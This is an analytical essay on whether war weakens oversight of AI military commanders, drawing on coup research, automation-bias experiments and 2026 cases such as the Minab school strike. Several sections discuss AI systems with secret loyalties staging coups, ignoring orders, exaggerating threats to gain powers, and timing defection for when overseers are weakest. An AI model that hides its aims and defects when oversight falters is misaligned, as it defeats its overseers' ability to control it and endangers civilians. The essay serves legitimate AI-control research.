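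A 2026 legal dispute shows how this works with a tool already in use. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the AI company Anthropic, whose policies bar using its Claude models in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk. US law defines such a risk as the risk that an adversary will subvert a product at any stage from design to maintenance, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation*. Anthropic called the label a pretext for punishing the company.

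Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reported that the Pentagon told a court Anthropic might disable or alter its model "before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. Anthropic replied, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that it cannot see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them beforehand. Both sides were trying to win the lawsuit. If Anthropic is right, its engineers could not step in during a wartime crisis, and the Pentagon's tests would be the last chance to find a flaw before the model entered service.

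The dispute also suggests how soon a tool becomes hard to remove. Hegseth said the military would stop using Claude "immediately", yet he allowed six months to phase it out to avoid disrupting critical operations, according to Fortune (2026). The military was reportedly using Claude at the time to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran. Large organisations are slow to replace any software, so the delay may have little to do with AI in particular. But Claude only supported decisions, and an AI that ran the air defence would presumably take longer to replace.

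### Early corruption still needs an occasion

Defenders of the wartime claim can reply that a corrupted system does no harm until it acts, so the circumstances in which it acts matter as well as the corruption. Forethought's own report partly supports them. Like Kempkey and colleagues, it warns that war could lead militaries to rush AI into service. In its fictional example, the head of a government AI project has planted secret loyalties in AI systems throughout the US military. He sends combat robots to surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power.

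The earlier stages can also occur during the war itself. A government in its third year of fighting will keep retraining and buying AI systems, perhaps with less care than in peacetime. The last good chance to find a hidden loyalty might then come during the war.

A simple product shows why both stages matter. For a system that someone has already corrupted,

P(disaster) = P(it passes the audits) × P(an occasion arises) × P(nobody stops it in time).

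Suppose the first two are 80% and 50%. If the occasion is the worst night of a war, when overseers have a 12% chance of noticing and reversing the defection, the third is 88% and the chance of disaster is about 35%. Raising either the auditors' or the wartime overseers' success rate by 12 percentage points cuts the chance of disaster to about 30%.

The practical question is which 12-point gain is easier to achieve. The wartime overseers would have to double their success rate while under bombardment. The auditors start from 20% and have weeks to work without being under attack, but if the loyalty's makers designed it to survive audits, more time may not help much.

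The reply gives a weaker explanation of why the occasion would be a war. Forethought says that once secretly loyal systems are in wide military use, the person they serve could order a coup at any time. He might prefer to act during a disputed election rather than an invasion, since he would presumably want the country intact. Better wartime oversight would not prevent defections that came in peacetime. In Christiano's scenario of ignored orders, AIs don't need to wait for a crisis to act, because people have already lost the means of making them obey.

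### Trusting a machine that is wrong

Keating, writing in October 2026, begins with Stanislav Petrov, presumably the kind of person that supporters of a "human in the loop" have in mind. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a computer warning of an American missile launch, correctly judged it false and chose not to alert his superiors. Keating worries that the human in the loop may instead be someone who believes the machine, like the analyst whose AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship's cargo was entirely false. US military planes took off in response before anyone caught the error. The danger he describes comes from people who use AI to decide whom to kill, and it does not require a machine with plans of its own. He thinks the bigger risk "may come from how the humans working with the systems behave".

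Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that her early career as an Air Force intelligence officer made the ship story all too believable. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she said. Bad officers don't tell colleagues how uncertain the data is and may never ask where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see its sources.

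Keating also says that as systems become more automated, total errors fall but the share caused by humans rises. That share can rise even when people make fewer mistakes. If automation cuts total errors from 100 a month to 50, and human errors from 40 to 30, the human share rises from 40% to 60%. His stronger argument is that people overlook signs of trouble that the machine has not flagged.

In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider traces the problem to overconfidence. She ran wargames in which players were on the brink of nuclear war, with no clear way to defuse the crisis or win. She gave them a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system and told them that the scope and duration of its effects were uncertain. Many players disregarded this uncertainty. Overestimating the weapon made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely, and players who knew little about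 nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use it.

She expects something similar with AI, though the weapon in her games was not AI. She cites experiments with new teachers and inexperienced investors that suggest AI makes novices especially likely to overrate their own judgment. Developers also design many AI systems to inspire confidence, so the output understates the uncertainty. She fears that in war, where an enemy will try to deceive both the software and its users, inexperienced soldiers will trust either everything the AI produces or nothing. Trusting everything leads to accidents and perhaps to a war nobody wanted, while trusting nothing leaves a force unable to respond.

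Schneider worries most about young soldiers, who may be reluctant to challenge a complicated system, and about new leaders with little military experience. A human who formally controls a nuclear launch could belong to either group. She also thinks authoritarian rulers who distrust their officers may replace them with AI agents that tend to support whatever the ruler already wants. That would remove the people most likely to object, as a secret loyalty would, but the ruler would do it openly.

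She doesn't oppose military AI, which she thinks could make war more discriminating and reduce the effects of fear, anger and fatigue. She recommends teaching leaders AI's limits, training users to question it and giving safety priority during development. Governments have also started to take human error seriously. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that an international political declaration on military AI and a draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons both refer to automation bias.

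### Whether errors and defections pass through the same gap

Defenders of the wartime claim answer that an officer who approves 400 proposals a day without reading them will approve a bad one whether it comes from stale data or from disloyalty. Evidence that people fail to catch AI errors is therefore also evidence of how they could miss a defection. This is a good argument about whether people would notice a defection, but a weaker one about whether they could reverse it. In most documented cases the AI only advised, so people could stop acting on its advice without having to take back control of an army.

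The rate at which officers catch ordinary errors probably overstates how often they would catch a defection. Honest errors sometimes fall on a town the duty officer knows well, but a disloyal AI can pick one she has never heard of. The two kinds of failure may also need different remedies. After the strike on a school in Minab, Palantir upgraded Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, according to Keating. That could catch an outdated map, but it would be little use against a disloyal system that carried out the review itself.

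The reply also doesn't show that oversight is weakest in a crisis. Officers may learn to trust an AI over years of smooth peacetime use and be no more trusting when war comes. Schneider's wargames offer some evidence that desperate people want to believe in a new technology, but all her players were in a crisis, so the games don't show how the same people would have judged the weapon outside one.

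The shared habit doesn't show which danger is greater. Suppose misplaced trust in AI kills 500 people in each year of a war, and a defection would kill a million. The expected deaths are equal if the chance of a defection is 1 in 2,000 per year. Nobody knows whether the real chance is above or below that. The lack of any recorded betrayal by an AI commander is weak evidence that the chance is low, because no government is known to have appointed one. AI laboratories' own agents did break into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. It is also doubtful that errors are the smaller disaster. Keating thinks an error like the ones in Gaza and Iran could start a world war if it happened between the United States and China.

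## The case that wartime oversight holds, or that losing some of it is worth the price

The arguments so far have all assumed that a crisis makes an AI commander harder to oversee. Experience with human commanders gives some reason to doubt this. In a war, bad plans fail within days, leaders who could lose their country have strong reason to watch their generals, and generals who fail can lose their posts. An AI commander might face the same scrutiny. Even someone who expects oversight to get worse can still think that a country under attack should accept this in return for a better defence.

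### Coups in wartime

The human act most like an AI commander's defection is a military coup, in which forces that exist to protect a government turn on it. If war weakened governments' control of their armies, coups should be more common in wartime. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found that coup risk fell during prolonged conflicts between states, and they found no evidence that war raised it. They used event history modelling, which estimates how the risk of an event changes with circumstances over time. They think a long war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups.

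Arbatli and Arbatli (2016), in *External threats and political survival*, found that between 1960 and 2000, a country in a militarised confrontation with another state was about 60% less likely to have a coup attempt in the following year. A normal risk of 5% a year would fall to 2%. The result held when they compared each country only with itself at other times, so it isn't just that countries with obedient armies get into more disputes. But a leader might still wait until the army was loyal before starting a confrontation, in which case the loyalty would explain the lower risk.

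According to Kim's *International Conflict, International Security Environment, and Military Coups* (2018), wars and militarised conflicts make coups less likely, while a chronically threatening environment makes them more likely. If AI commanders followed the same pattern, the long, tense years before and after a war would be more dangerous than the war itself.

*Protecting the State* (McMahon 2015) offers an explanation, using a game-theoretic model that McMahon developed with Branislav Slantchev. An army that overthrows its government must then defeat the foreign enemy too, so a stronger enemy makes a coup less attractive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general values ruling the country at 10 and serving it loyally at 4, and gets nothing if his coup fails or the country falls. A coup has a 60% chance of success.

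| | Country survives after a coup | Country survives if he is loyal | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enemy | 95% | 98% | 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 = 5.7 | 0.98 × 4 = 3.9 |
| Strong enemy | 40% | 70% | 0.6 × 0.40 × 10 = 2.4 | 0.70 × 4 = 2.8 |

The general rebels when the government's enemy is weak and stays loyal when the enemy is strong. McMahon concludes that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the army loyal by combining rewards with limits on its power, though this sometimes makes the army less able to fight.

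The danger in his model comes when the army knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who believes the enemy is strong may build up the army and count on the threat to keep it loyal. If the generals know that the enemy is weak, they are in the situation described in the table's first row, but with a bigger army.

An AI commander would often know more about the enemy than its government does. An air-defence AI combines the reports from every radar, and the cabinet may see the enemy only through the AI's summaries. The AI could exaggerate the raids to get wider powers. Fear of a foreign enemy restrains an AI only if it depends on its country surviving. An AI that doesn't care who wins, or expects the victors to keep it running, has no such fear.

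Talmadge and Piplani's explanation may not apply to AI commanders either. War may well keep officers too busy or too far apart to plot together, but an AI commander doesn't need fellow plotters if crews carry out its orders by default.

Another limitation is that these studies measure how often soldiers attempt coups, whereas the wartime claim is about the chance of noticing and reversing a defection. Generals might attempt fewer coups in wartime out of patriotism or fear of the enemy, even if nobody was watching them. The research is therefore a reason to expect fewer defections in war, at least from an AI with a stake in its country's survival, but it provides little evidence about whether overseers would catch one.

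Coups are also only the most visible kind of disloyalty. White, a guest writer at *Political Violence at a Glance*, points out that focusing on coups neglects less obvious military involvement in politics. An AI that quietly ignored some of its orders would be closer to this kind of involvement than to a coup. *Crises and Crisis Generations* offers some evidence that armies withdraw from government faster after international crises that end in defeat or stalemate. However, the withdrawal happens after the crisis is over and can be slow. In China, the army left governing bodies only in the 1980s, when officers who had been juniors in the Korean War reached senior posts.

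### Generals who lost their commands

The US Army of the Second World War is a well-known example of strict wartime accountability. The Army removed 16 of its 155 division commanders and gave five of them other positions. These figures appear in Marine Corps Base Quantico's *MCU speaker criticizes lack of accountability in Army brass*, an account of a talk by Thomas Ricks, a military journalist who wrote *The Generals*. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had also drawn up a list of 600 officers the Army could do without. When members of Congress objected to one dismissal, he told them he would leave if the officer stayed.

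Five commanders of corps, the formations above divisions, also lost their posts, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Command and Accountability*. Marshall had seen this done in the First World War, when General John Pershing removed at least six division commanders and two corps commanders, according to HistoryNet.

Some of these generals were dismissed for incompetence and others because they didn't suit the job, according to Stars and Stripes' *Book review* of *The Generals*. An AI that planned to defect later would pass this test of competence by winning battles.

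Still, such a rule could help overseers who suspect an AI commander. Marshall didn't have to show that a general was disloyal, or even explain why he had failed, before removing him. If an AI left a power station undefended and a missile destroyed it, a cabinet that followed Marshall's practice could remove the AI from command without settling whether it had made a mistake. US commanders did something similar in 2003 when they withdrew Patriot missile batteries, which are partly automated.

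Replacing commanders who fail works only if the first failure is survivable. Ricks said that Marshall's commanders had 90 days to succeed, but an AI could do permanent damage in one night. Marshall could also replace a failed general with a different man, whereas a government that replaced its AI with another copy of the same model would get an AI with the same aims.

War doesn't always make armies this strict with commanders. The Wilson Quarterly's *Failure to Lead* reports that superiors in Vietnam cautioned generals such as William DePuy for removing officers. It attributes the decline in strictness partly to the Army's growing bureaucracy and its need to protect its interests against the other services. The Claremont Review of Books objects that Ricks offers no statistics to show that the Army dismissed a larger share of commanders in the Second World War than in later wars, or that the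 dismissals helped it win.

Congress also monitored the war effort. From 1941, a Senate committee under Harry Truman investigated waste and profiteering in military production. The Truman Committee is a good example of legislators scrutinising an executive at war, but it mainly examined contracts and spending, so it would have posed little threat to a disloyal commander who kept within budget. Secrecy also limited what it could investigate. In 1943, Truman dropped an inquiry into the secret atomic bomb project at the request of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war.

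### The Pentagon's preference for speed

Others accept that scrutiny will suffer and think the gain is worth it. Hegseth took this position in an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He issued it on 9 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In a passage headed "Speed Wins", which CNAS quotes, he ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment. He argues that this is because military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, but he doesn't estimate either risk.

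He doesn't define alignment either. The term could mean keeping an AI from pursuing its own aims, but it could also cover whether a chatbot refuses lawful requests. Later in the memorandum he rejects models with ideological "tuning" and asks for models whose usage policies don't limit lawful military uses, so he may not have been thinking of a disloyal AI commander.

The practical instructions affect oversight more than that one sentence does. Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to remove obstacles to rapid fielding, including testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth also wants the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. An auditor who began a six-week examination on the day a model was released would still be working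 when it went into service.

Agent Network, one of the seven projects in the memorandum, comes fairly close to an AI commander. It is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The agents could remain advisers, but they would advise on nearly everything a commander does.

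Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the memorandum for measuring success by the speed of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This criticism is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asks for the effect on missions to be measured.

The US Navy has since made the same trade-off. Its strategy creates an "AI War Council" that would pre-approve wartime changes to the rules on data sharing, classification and deployment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy also wants language models and AI agents on its warships that keep working when an enemy jams communications, when the crew could still supervise them without headquarters.

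Congress may limit how far this goes. The House and Senate committee versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to develop frameworks for governing AI and to set up teams to oversee and assess models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. If such a requirement became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

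### When a misaligned agent is worth using

Hegseth asserts that speed is worth the risk, and decision theory can show when he would be right. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that people often delegate to others whose aims differ from their own. An investor pays a financial adviser who charges more than she would like because he knows more than she does. Whether to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its "reach", meaning the problems and options open to it.

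Letting an agent decide everything is very hard to justify, because it takes more trust than most people would place in a human general. Even if the agent shares the principal's values, she must trust its forecasts completely. Whenever she learns that it expects an outcome to be worth at least a certain amount, she must also expect the outcome to be worth at least that much. If its values might differ from hers, then for any two actions it could take, learning what it believes and wants must lead her to prefer whichever one it prefers.

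Delegating a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify. Herrmann and colleagues score each party as follows, and a lower score is better:

score = expected loss from wrong decisions − expected gain from right ones

A wrong decision can mean taking a losing gamble or passing up a winning one. The principal should delegate if the agent scores at least as well on the problems it would face as she does on the problems she would face.

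In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens any box with an expected payoff of zero or more. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those plus two more that always pay. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, and Bob's lower score means she should let him choose. The average payoff is about 0.67 from her boxes and 1.9 from his. Alice would still come out ahead if Bob charged a fee of 1 each time, even though the fee makes his interests differ from hers. Even an agent who tried to minimise her payoff could be worth using if his worst option was better than her best. However, an agent with access to more options can also do more harm, because some of those options may be much worse.

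The same reasoning applies to air defence. Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles a night for 30 nights. Human staff would let 30 through each night, and an AI would let through 10. But the AI gives more weight to protecting military bases than the cabinet does and places its batteries accordingly, which the cabinet considers as bad as another eight missiles getting through each night. The harm under the AI is then equivalent to 18 missiles a night, compared with 30 under the staff, a difference of 360 over the month. The AI is the better choice as long as the cabinet considers its bias less bad than 20 more missiles getting through each night.

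### An AI that chooses when to diverge

The bias in that example is present every night, so the cabinet can measure it in the first week and change its mind. Suppose instead that the AI has no such bias but might be disloyal, and that a disloyal AI would choose when to act on its own aims. Until then, a disloyal AI would let through 10 missiles a night, the same as a loyal one. Its record would show a saving of 20 a night, so a cabinet that went by results would prefer it to the biased AI, which saves 12.

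Over a month of good behaviour it would save 600 missiles. Say the cabinet puts the chance of disloyalty at 10% and counts losing the war as equivalent to 10,000 missiles. If a defection loses the war unless overseers notice and reverse it in time, and *c* is the chance that they do, the expected cost is

0.1 × (1 − *c*) × 10,000.

The opening section's invented figures for *c* were 54% in a quiet week and 12% on the worst night of a war.

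| When a disloyal AI would defect | *c* | Expected cost | Net result of using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When oversight is as good as in a quiet week | 54% | 460 | 140 saved |
| On the worst night | 12% | 880 | 280 lost |

This calculation counts a full month of savings even for a disloyal AI, but correcting for that would worsen either result by at most 60. The AI is equally competent and equally likely to be disloyal in both rows. Using it is worthwhile in the first row but not in the second, only because in the second the AI defects when its overseers are weakest. An AI that compared its chance of capture with the defection threshold described earlier would have a reason to pick that night.

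The rule that Herrmann and colleagues propose still applies after this change, because it was already based on expected results. But the principal can no longer estimate those results from the agent's record. Their paper leaves sequences of decisions for future work, except for a sketch in which the principal learns by repeated trials whether to delegate. In their preliminary simulations she tended towards the right answer, which they consider unsurprising because each choice had a fixed average payoff. An AI that behaves well until the ninth night has no fixed average payoff for her to learn. Herrmann and colleagues also warn that learning by trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

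Greater competence is not a clear advantage if the AI may be disloyal. If an AI's bias is constant, stopping more missiles makes it more worth using. A more capable disloyal AI would also stop more missiles, but it might be better at choosing when to act disloyally and at hiding what it had done.

Supporters of the Pentagon's position can reply that this example leaves out the best reason for using AI, which is that the country might lose the war without it. If the AI cut the chance of an ordinary defeat from 20% to 10%, that would be worth another 1,000 missiles. The total benefit would then be 1,600, well above the expected loss of 880 even on the worst night. So Hegseth could be right about a war in which AI greatly affects the outcome, but he would be wrong about one the country was likely to win or lose regardless. The enemy can make the same calculation, though. If both sides adopt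 AI commanders, much of the military advantage may cancel out, while each side still risks its own AI being disloyal. The race can continue even if both sides would prefer to stop, because neither would want to be the only one without an AI.

A cabinet can also reduce the possible loss from a defection. If it kept enough batteries under local crews to halve that loss to 5,000, the expected loss on the worst night would fall to 440. Using the AI would then be worthwhile even if it had no effect on who won the war, provided the crews did nearly as well as the AI with the batteries they kept. Herrmann and colleagues find this limited kind of delegation easiest to defend. The cabinet would have to keep those limits in place on the worst night, when officers would be under the most pressure to hand the remaining batteries to the AI.

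## Whether time pressure makes people check machine advice less

Nearly every argument so far depends on what a duty officer does when the AI commander gives her a plan. Supporters of the wartime claim think a crisis will make her check it less, while others think she will have stopped checking long before. Researchers have tested how people treat machine advice, both in laboratories and in hospitals, and there are some cases from recent wars. In all of these, a human still formally decided.

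A crisis could weaken her checking in three ways that writers often merge. She may have less time, so that she can't finish a ten-minute check in the 40 seconds available. She may be less willing to check, even with an hour to spare. Or she may have less information, because jamming has cut off the second radar that would have shown the plan was wrong. Her chance of catching a bad plan is a product:

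P(she has time) × P(she checks, given time) × P(the check exposes the fault)

If the three figures were, for illustration, 90%, 80% and 70%, the officer would catch about half of the bad plans. Halving any one of them would reduce that to about a quarter, so a rise in missed errors isn't enough to identify the cause. The cause matters because each has a different remedy. A compulsory pause, for example, won't help an officer who has nothing to check against and needs a second source of data.

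### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to identify each as friendly or enemy. They then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the source as well tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct. Sometimes the cadets received no recommendation.

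For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They took only the 702 participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The 2022 experiment found that automation bias varies with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little become overconfident.

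The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate how often people accept wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and views of AI.

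Cadets and the public showed similar levels of algorithm aversion (undue distrust of machine advice), rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. Both figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they looked for cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the cadets' 516 trials almost match the number of easy trials in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The study may therefore have counted cadets as rejecting correct advice when the AI agreed with their correct first answer and they kept that answer.

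Military training might explain why the cadets did better. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was not (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% against 11.4%). However, the paper does not prove that training was the cause. Knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed bad advice, which counts against the idea that AI education protected the cadets.

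The experiment also can't show the effect of time pressure. Everyone had either 10 or 7 seconds per picture, and Kahn and colleagues don't report a separate effect for the time limit. The only untimed rounds were for practice. The experiment also measured only one kind of automation bias, following bad advice, and left out the failure to act when a machine raises no alarm. For example, if an air-defence AI leaves a power station undefended, the duty officer may see no strange recommendation to reject.

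### Experiments that change the deadline

The clearest experiments on deadlines used civilians. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so military experiments that vary the deadline are probably lacking.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to use logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, and others saw no timer.

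| Help from the AI | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Recommendation comes first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Person answers first, then sees the recommendation | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

When the recommendation came first, the timer made people significantly more likely to follow poor advice. Relying on the AI was still fairly sensible, because people without it lost 15 points under the timer and people with it lost only three. Similarly, an officer might be right to rely on a good air-defence AI during every raid except one in which it defected.

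People who saw the recommendation first took an average of 76 seconds per alien without the timer and 41 seconds with it. The timer suggested 60 seconds and only turned red when it ran out, so they left an average of 19 seconds unused. This suggests that a deadline can reduce people's willingness to check as well as the time they have for it, though some may have hurried to treat more aliens.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without the timer. Their reliance on poor advice didn't rise significantly under the timer (51% against 56%), apparently because people who had worked with it kept hurrying after it was removed. If officers do the same, they would check advice less during the first bad week of a war and almost as little in the quiet weeks that follow.

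Swaroop and colleagues could also use people's behaviour in the first half of a session to predict who would rely too heavily on the AI in the second half. An armed force could use such a test to choose its duty officers. An AI commander could also learn which officers rely on it too heavily. If it wanted to get bad advice accepted, it might do better to wait for one of those officers to be on shift than to wait for a war.

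A study of experts had a less clear result. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts assessed half of the images under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, they abandoned a correct estimate because of a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it moved their estimates closer to the AI's and made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. An earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), counted only 38 of these reversals, too few to detect a modest change in how often they happen.

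*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) uses "time pressure" in a different sense. In the experiment, 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, they judged from memory whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. The system improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for the shortest time, but its errors lowered their accuracy in every condition. Extra time to answer would have helped little once the faces were gone, so the experiment mainly limited the information people could use to check the system, much as a jammed radar would.

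*Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance on AI, overstates the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools by calling it "robust". Two of the supporting studies it lists, one by Swaroop and colleagues and one by Hua and colleagues, each found a significant effect only in the second experiment. Rosbach and colleagues also note that some earlier studies found less reliance on automation when time was short.

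None of these experiments reproduces the long record of good behaviour that a patient, disloyal AI would have. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The people choosing medicines for aliens received poor advice about four times in ten. An officer who had received no poor advice for three years would probably be easier to fool than they were.

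### Higher stakes can make people check more

Money at stake seems to make people more careful, whereas the wartime claim treats urgency as a reason to expect less checking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026) reports several experiments in which participants could decline to answer. Having money at stake made people ask for AI advice less often and override it more often. It also made them more accurate when AI advice was available.

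*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that people who stood to lose money took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, yet used the advice less well overall. A tight deadline made people rely on the advice more and lowered their accuracy. Higher stakes may therefore make an officer spend longer on an AI's advice without making her better at spotting its errors.

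Small payments are a poor substitute for the danger of an attack on a city, because they give people a reason to try harder without frightening them much. The participants could lose only money, whereas in a real raid careful checking could delay a launch and lead to deaths. These experiments are evidence against the view that high stakes always reduce checking, but they don't show whether fear would make a battery crew check more or less.

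### What happens when time runs out

What happens when a person does nothing helps explain some of the conflicting results. Swaroop and colleagues describe research in which Cao and co-authors limited the time people had to revise their answers after seeing the AI's. This usually reduced reliance on the AI. People who ran out of time presumably kept their original answers.

An AI commander reverses this because its plans take effect by default. An officer might run out of time with 60 of a shift's 400 proposals unread. Those 60 are carried out if proposals go ahead unless she objects, but not if each one needs her approval.

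The West Point cadets also committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which helped them resist it. An officer who opens a finished campaign plan from an AI has usually not formed her own. She is closer to the people who saw the recommendation first, who followed poor advice 59% of the time when timed. A command could have its officers sketch a plan before they see the AI's, but this would use up time the AI was meant to save.

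The strategic studies scholar James Johnson gave a related worry its name in his 2022 article *The AI Commander Problem*. He disputes the belief that AI can make up for human weakness in combat while humans keep meaningful control, because he thinks it neglects the psychology of working with machines and the speed and confusion of future war. He argues that as people come to think and act through AI systems, the systems will become strategic actors in practice, without anyone appointing them to that role.

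Johnson's problem doesn't require misalignment, since a perfectly loyal AI could acquire command this way. He argues from psychology and offers no new experiment. The results on deadlines support him when the machine answers first and silence counts as consent. The cadets' results suggest that deference is less automatic than he fears, at least among people who answer before getting advice and know how well its source has been tested.

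### The first day of the Iran war

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, and software generated hundreds of the strike coordinates, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but people could have had longer to check each one, because many people can work at once and planners choose some targets before a war begins.

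The number of reviewers matters more than the pace. Kahn and colleagues recount that before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 2,000 people worked on 1,000 targets for 24 hours, each target would get 48 person-hours of work. With 20 people, each would get about 29 minutes. AI can therefore reduce the time for checking even when the enemy sets no deadline, because a government employs fewer people to do the same work.

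In one of the 28 February strikes, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. US investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by mid-September.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separating them went up between 2013 and 2016. According to CNN's sources, cited by Air Force Times, US Central Command created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands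 of targets*, investigators identified two main failures: staff missed an analyst's note about the school, and the relevant computer systems did not share data.

None of this shows what AI contributed. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified it. Without an answer, we can't tell whether software proposed the school, software only processed coordinates that people had chosen, or AI played no part in the strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) warns against studying the chatbot apart from the larger targeting system. Most of the reported failures at Minab were in that larger system.

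Those failures seem to come mainly from a lack of information. A reviewer who spent an hour with the same outdated database would still have seen a military compound. But Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so a reviewer with time and a reason for doubt could have discovered it. The case doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the information or, if someone did, whether they lacked time or simply didn't doubt it.

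It gives some support to the view that the danger arises before a war. The map had been wrong for about a decade, and staff could have corrected it in that time without pressure. The Pentagon has also lost some of its means of learning from such errors. According to Military Times, a review by its inspector general, released in May, found that its programme for preventing civilian harm had lost staff and funding for a data platform, and that its senior committee had stopped meeting.

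### The Chinese ship

A second case from the same war shows how an error can seem more authoritative as it is passed on. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their report relies on four unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved commented. Other outlets have repeated the story without independently confirming it.

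In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The answer drew on public sources and secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. In the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied that mixture of sources, while in other accounts the chatbot combined them.

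The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Officers are used to trusting documents in that format, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found the error and called off the operation.

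Supporters of the wartime claim can say that the false report got past everyone who handled it until the last moment. The second use of AI made matters worse by removing the signs that might have prompted a question. Anyone reading the chatbot's raw answer would have known where it came from, but the finished report looked like an ordinary document. A reader's willingness to question AI wouldn't have helped if she didn't know that AI was involved.

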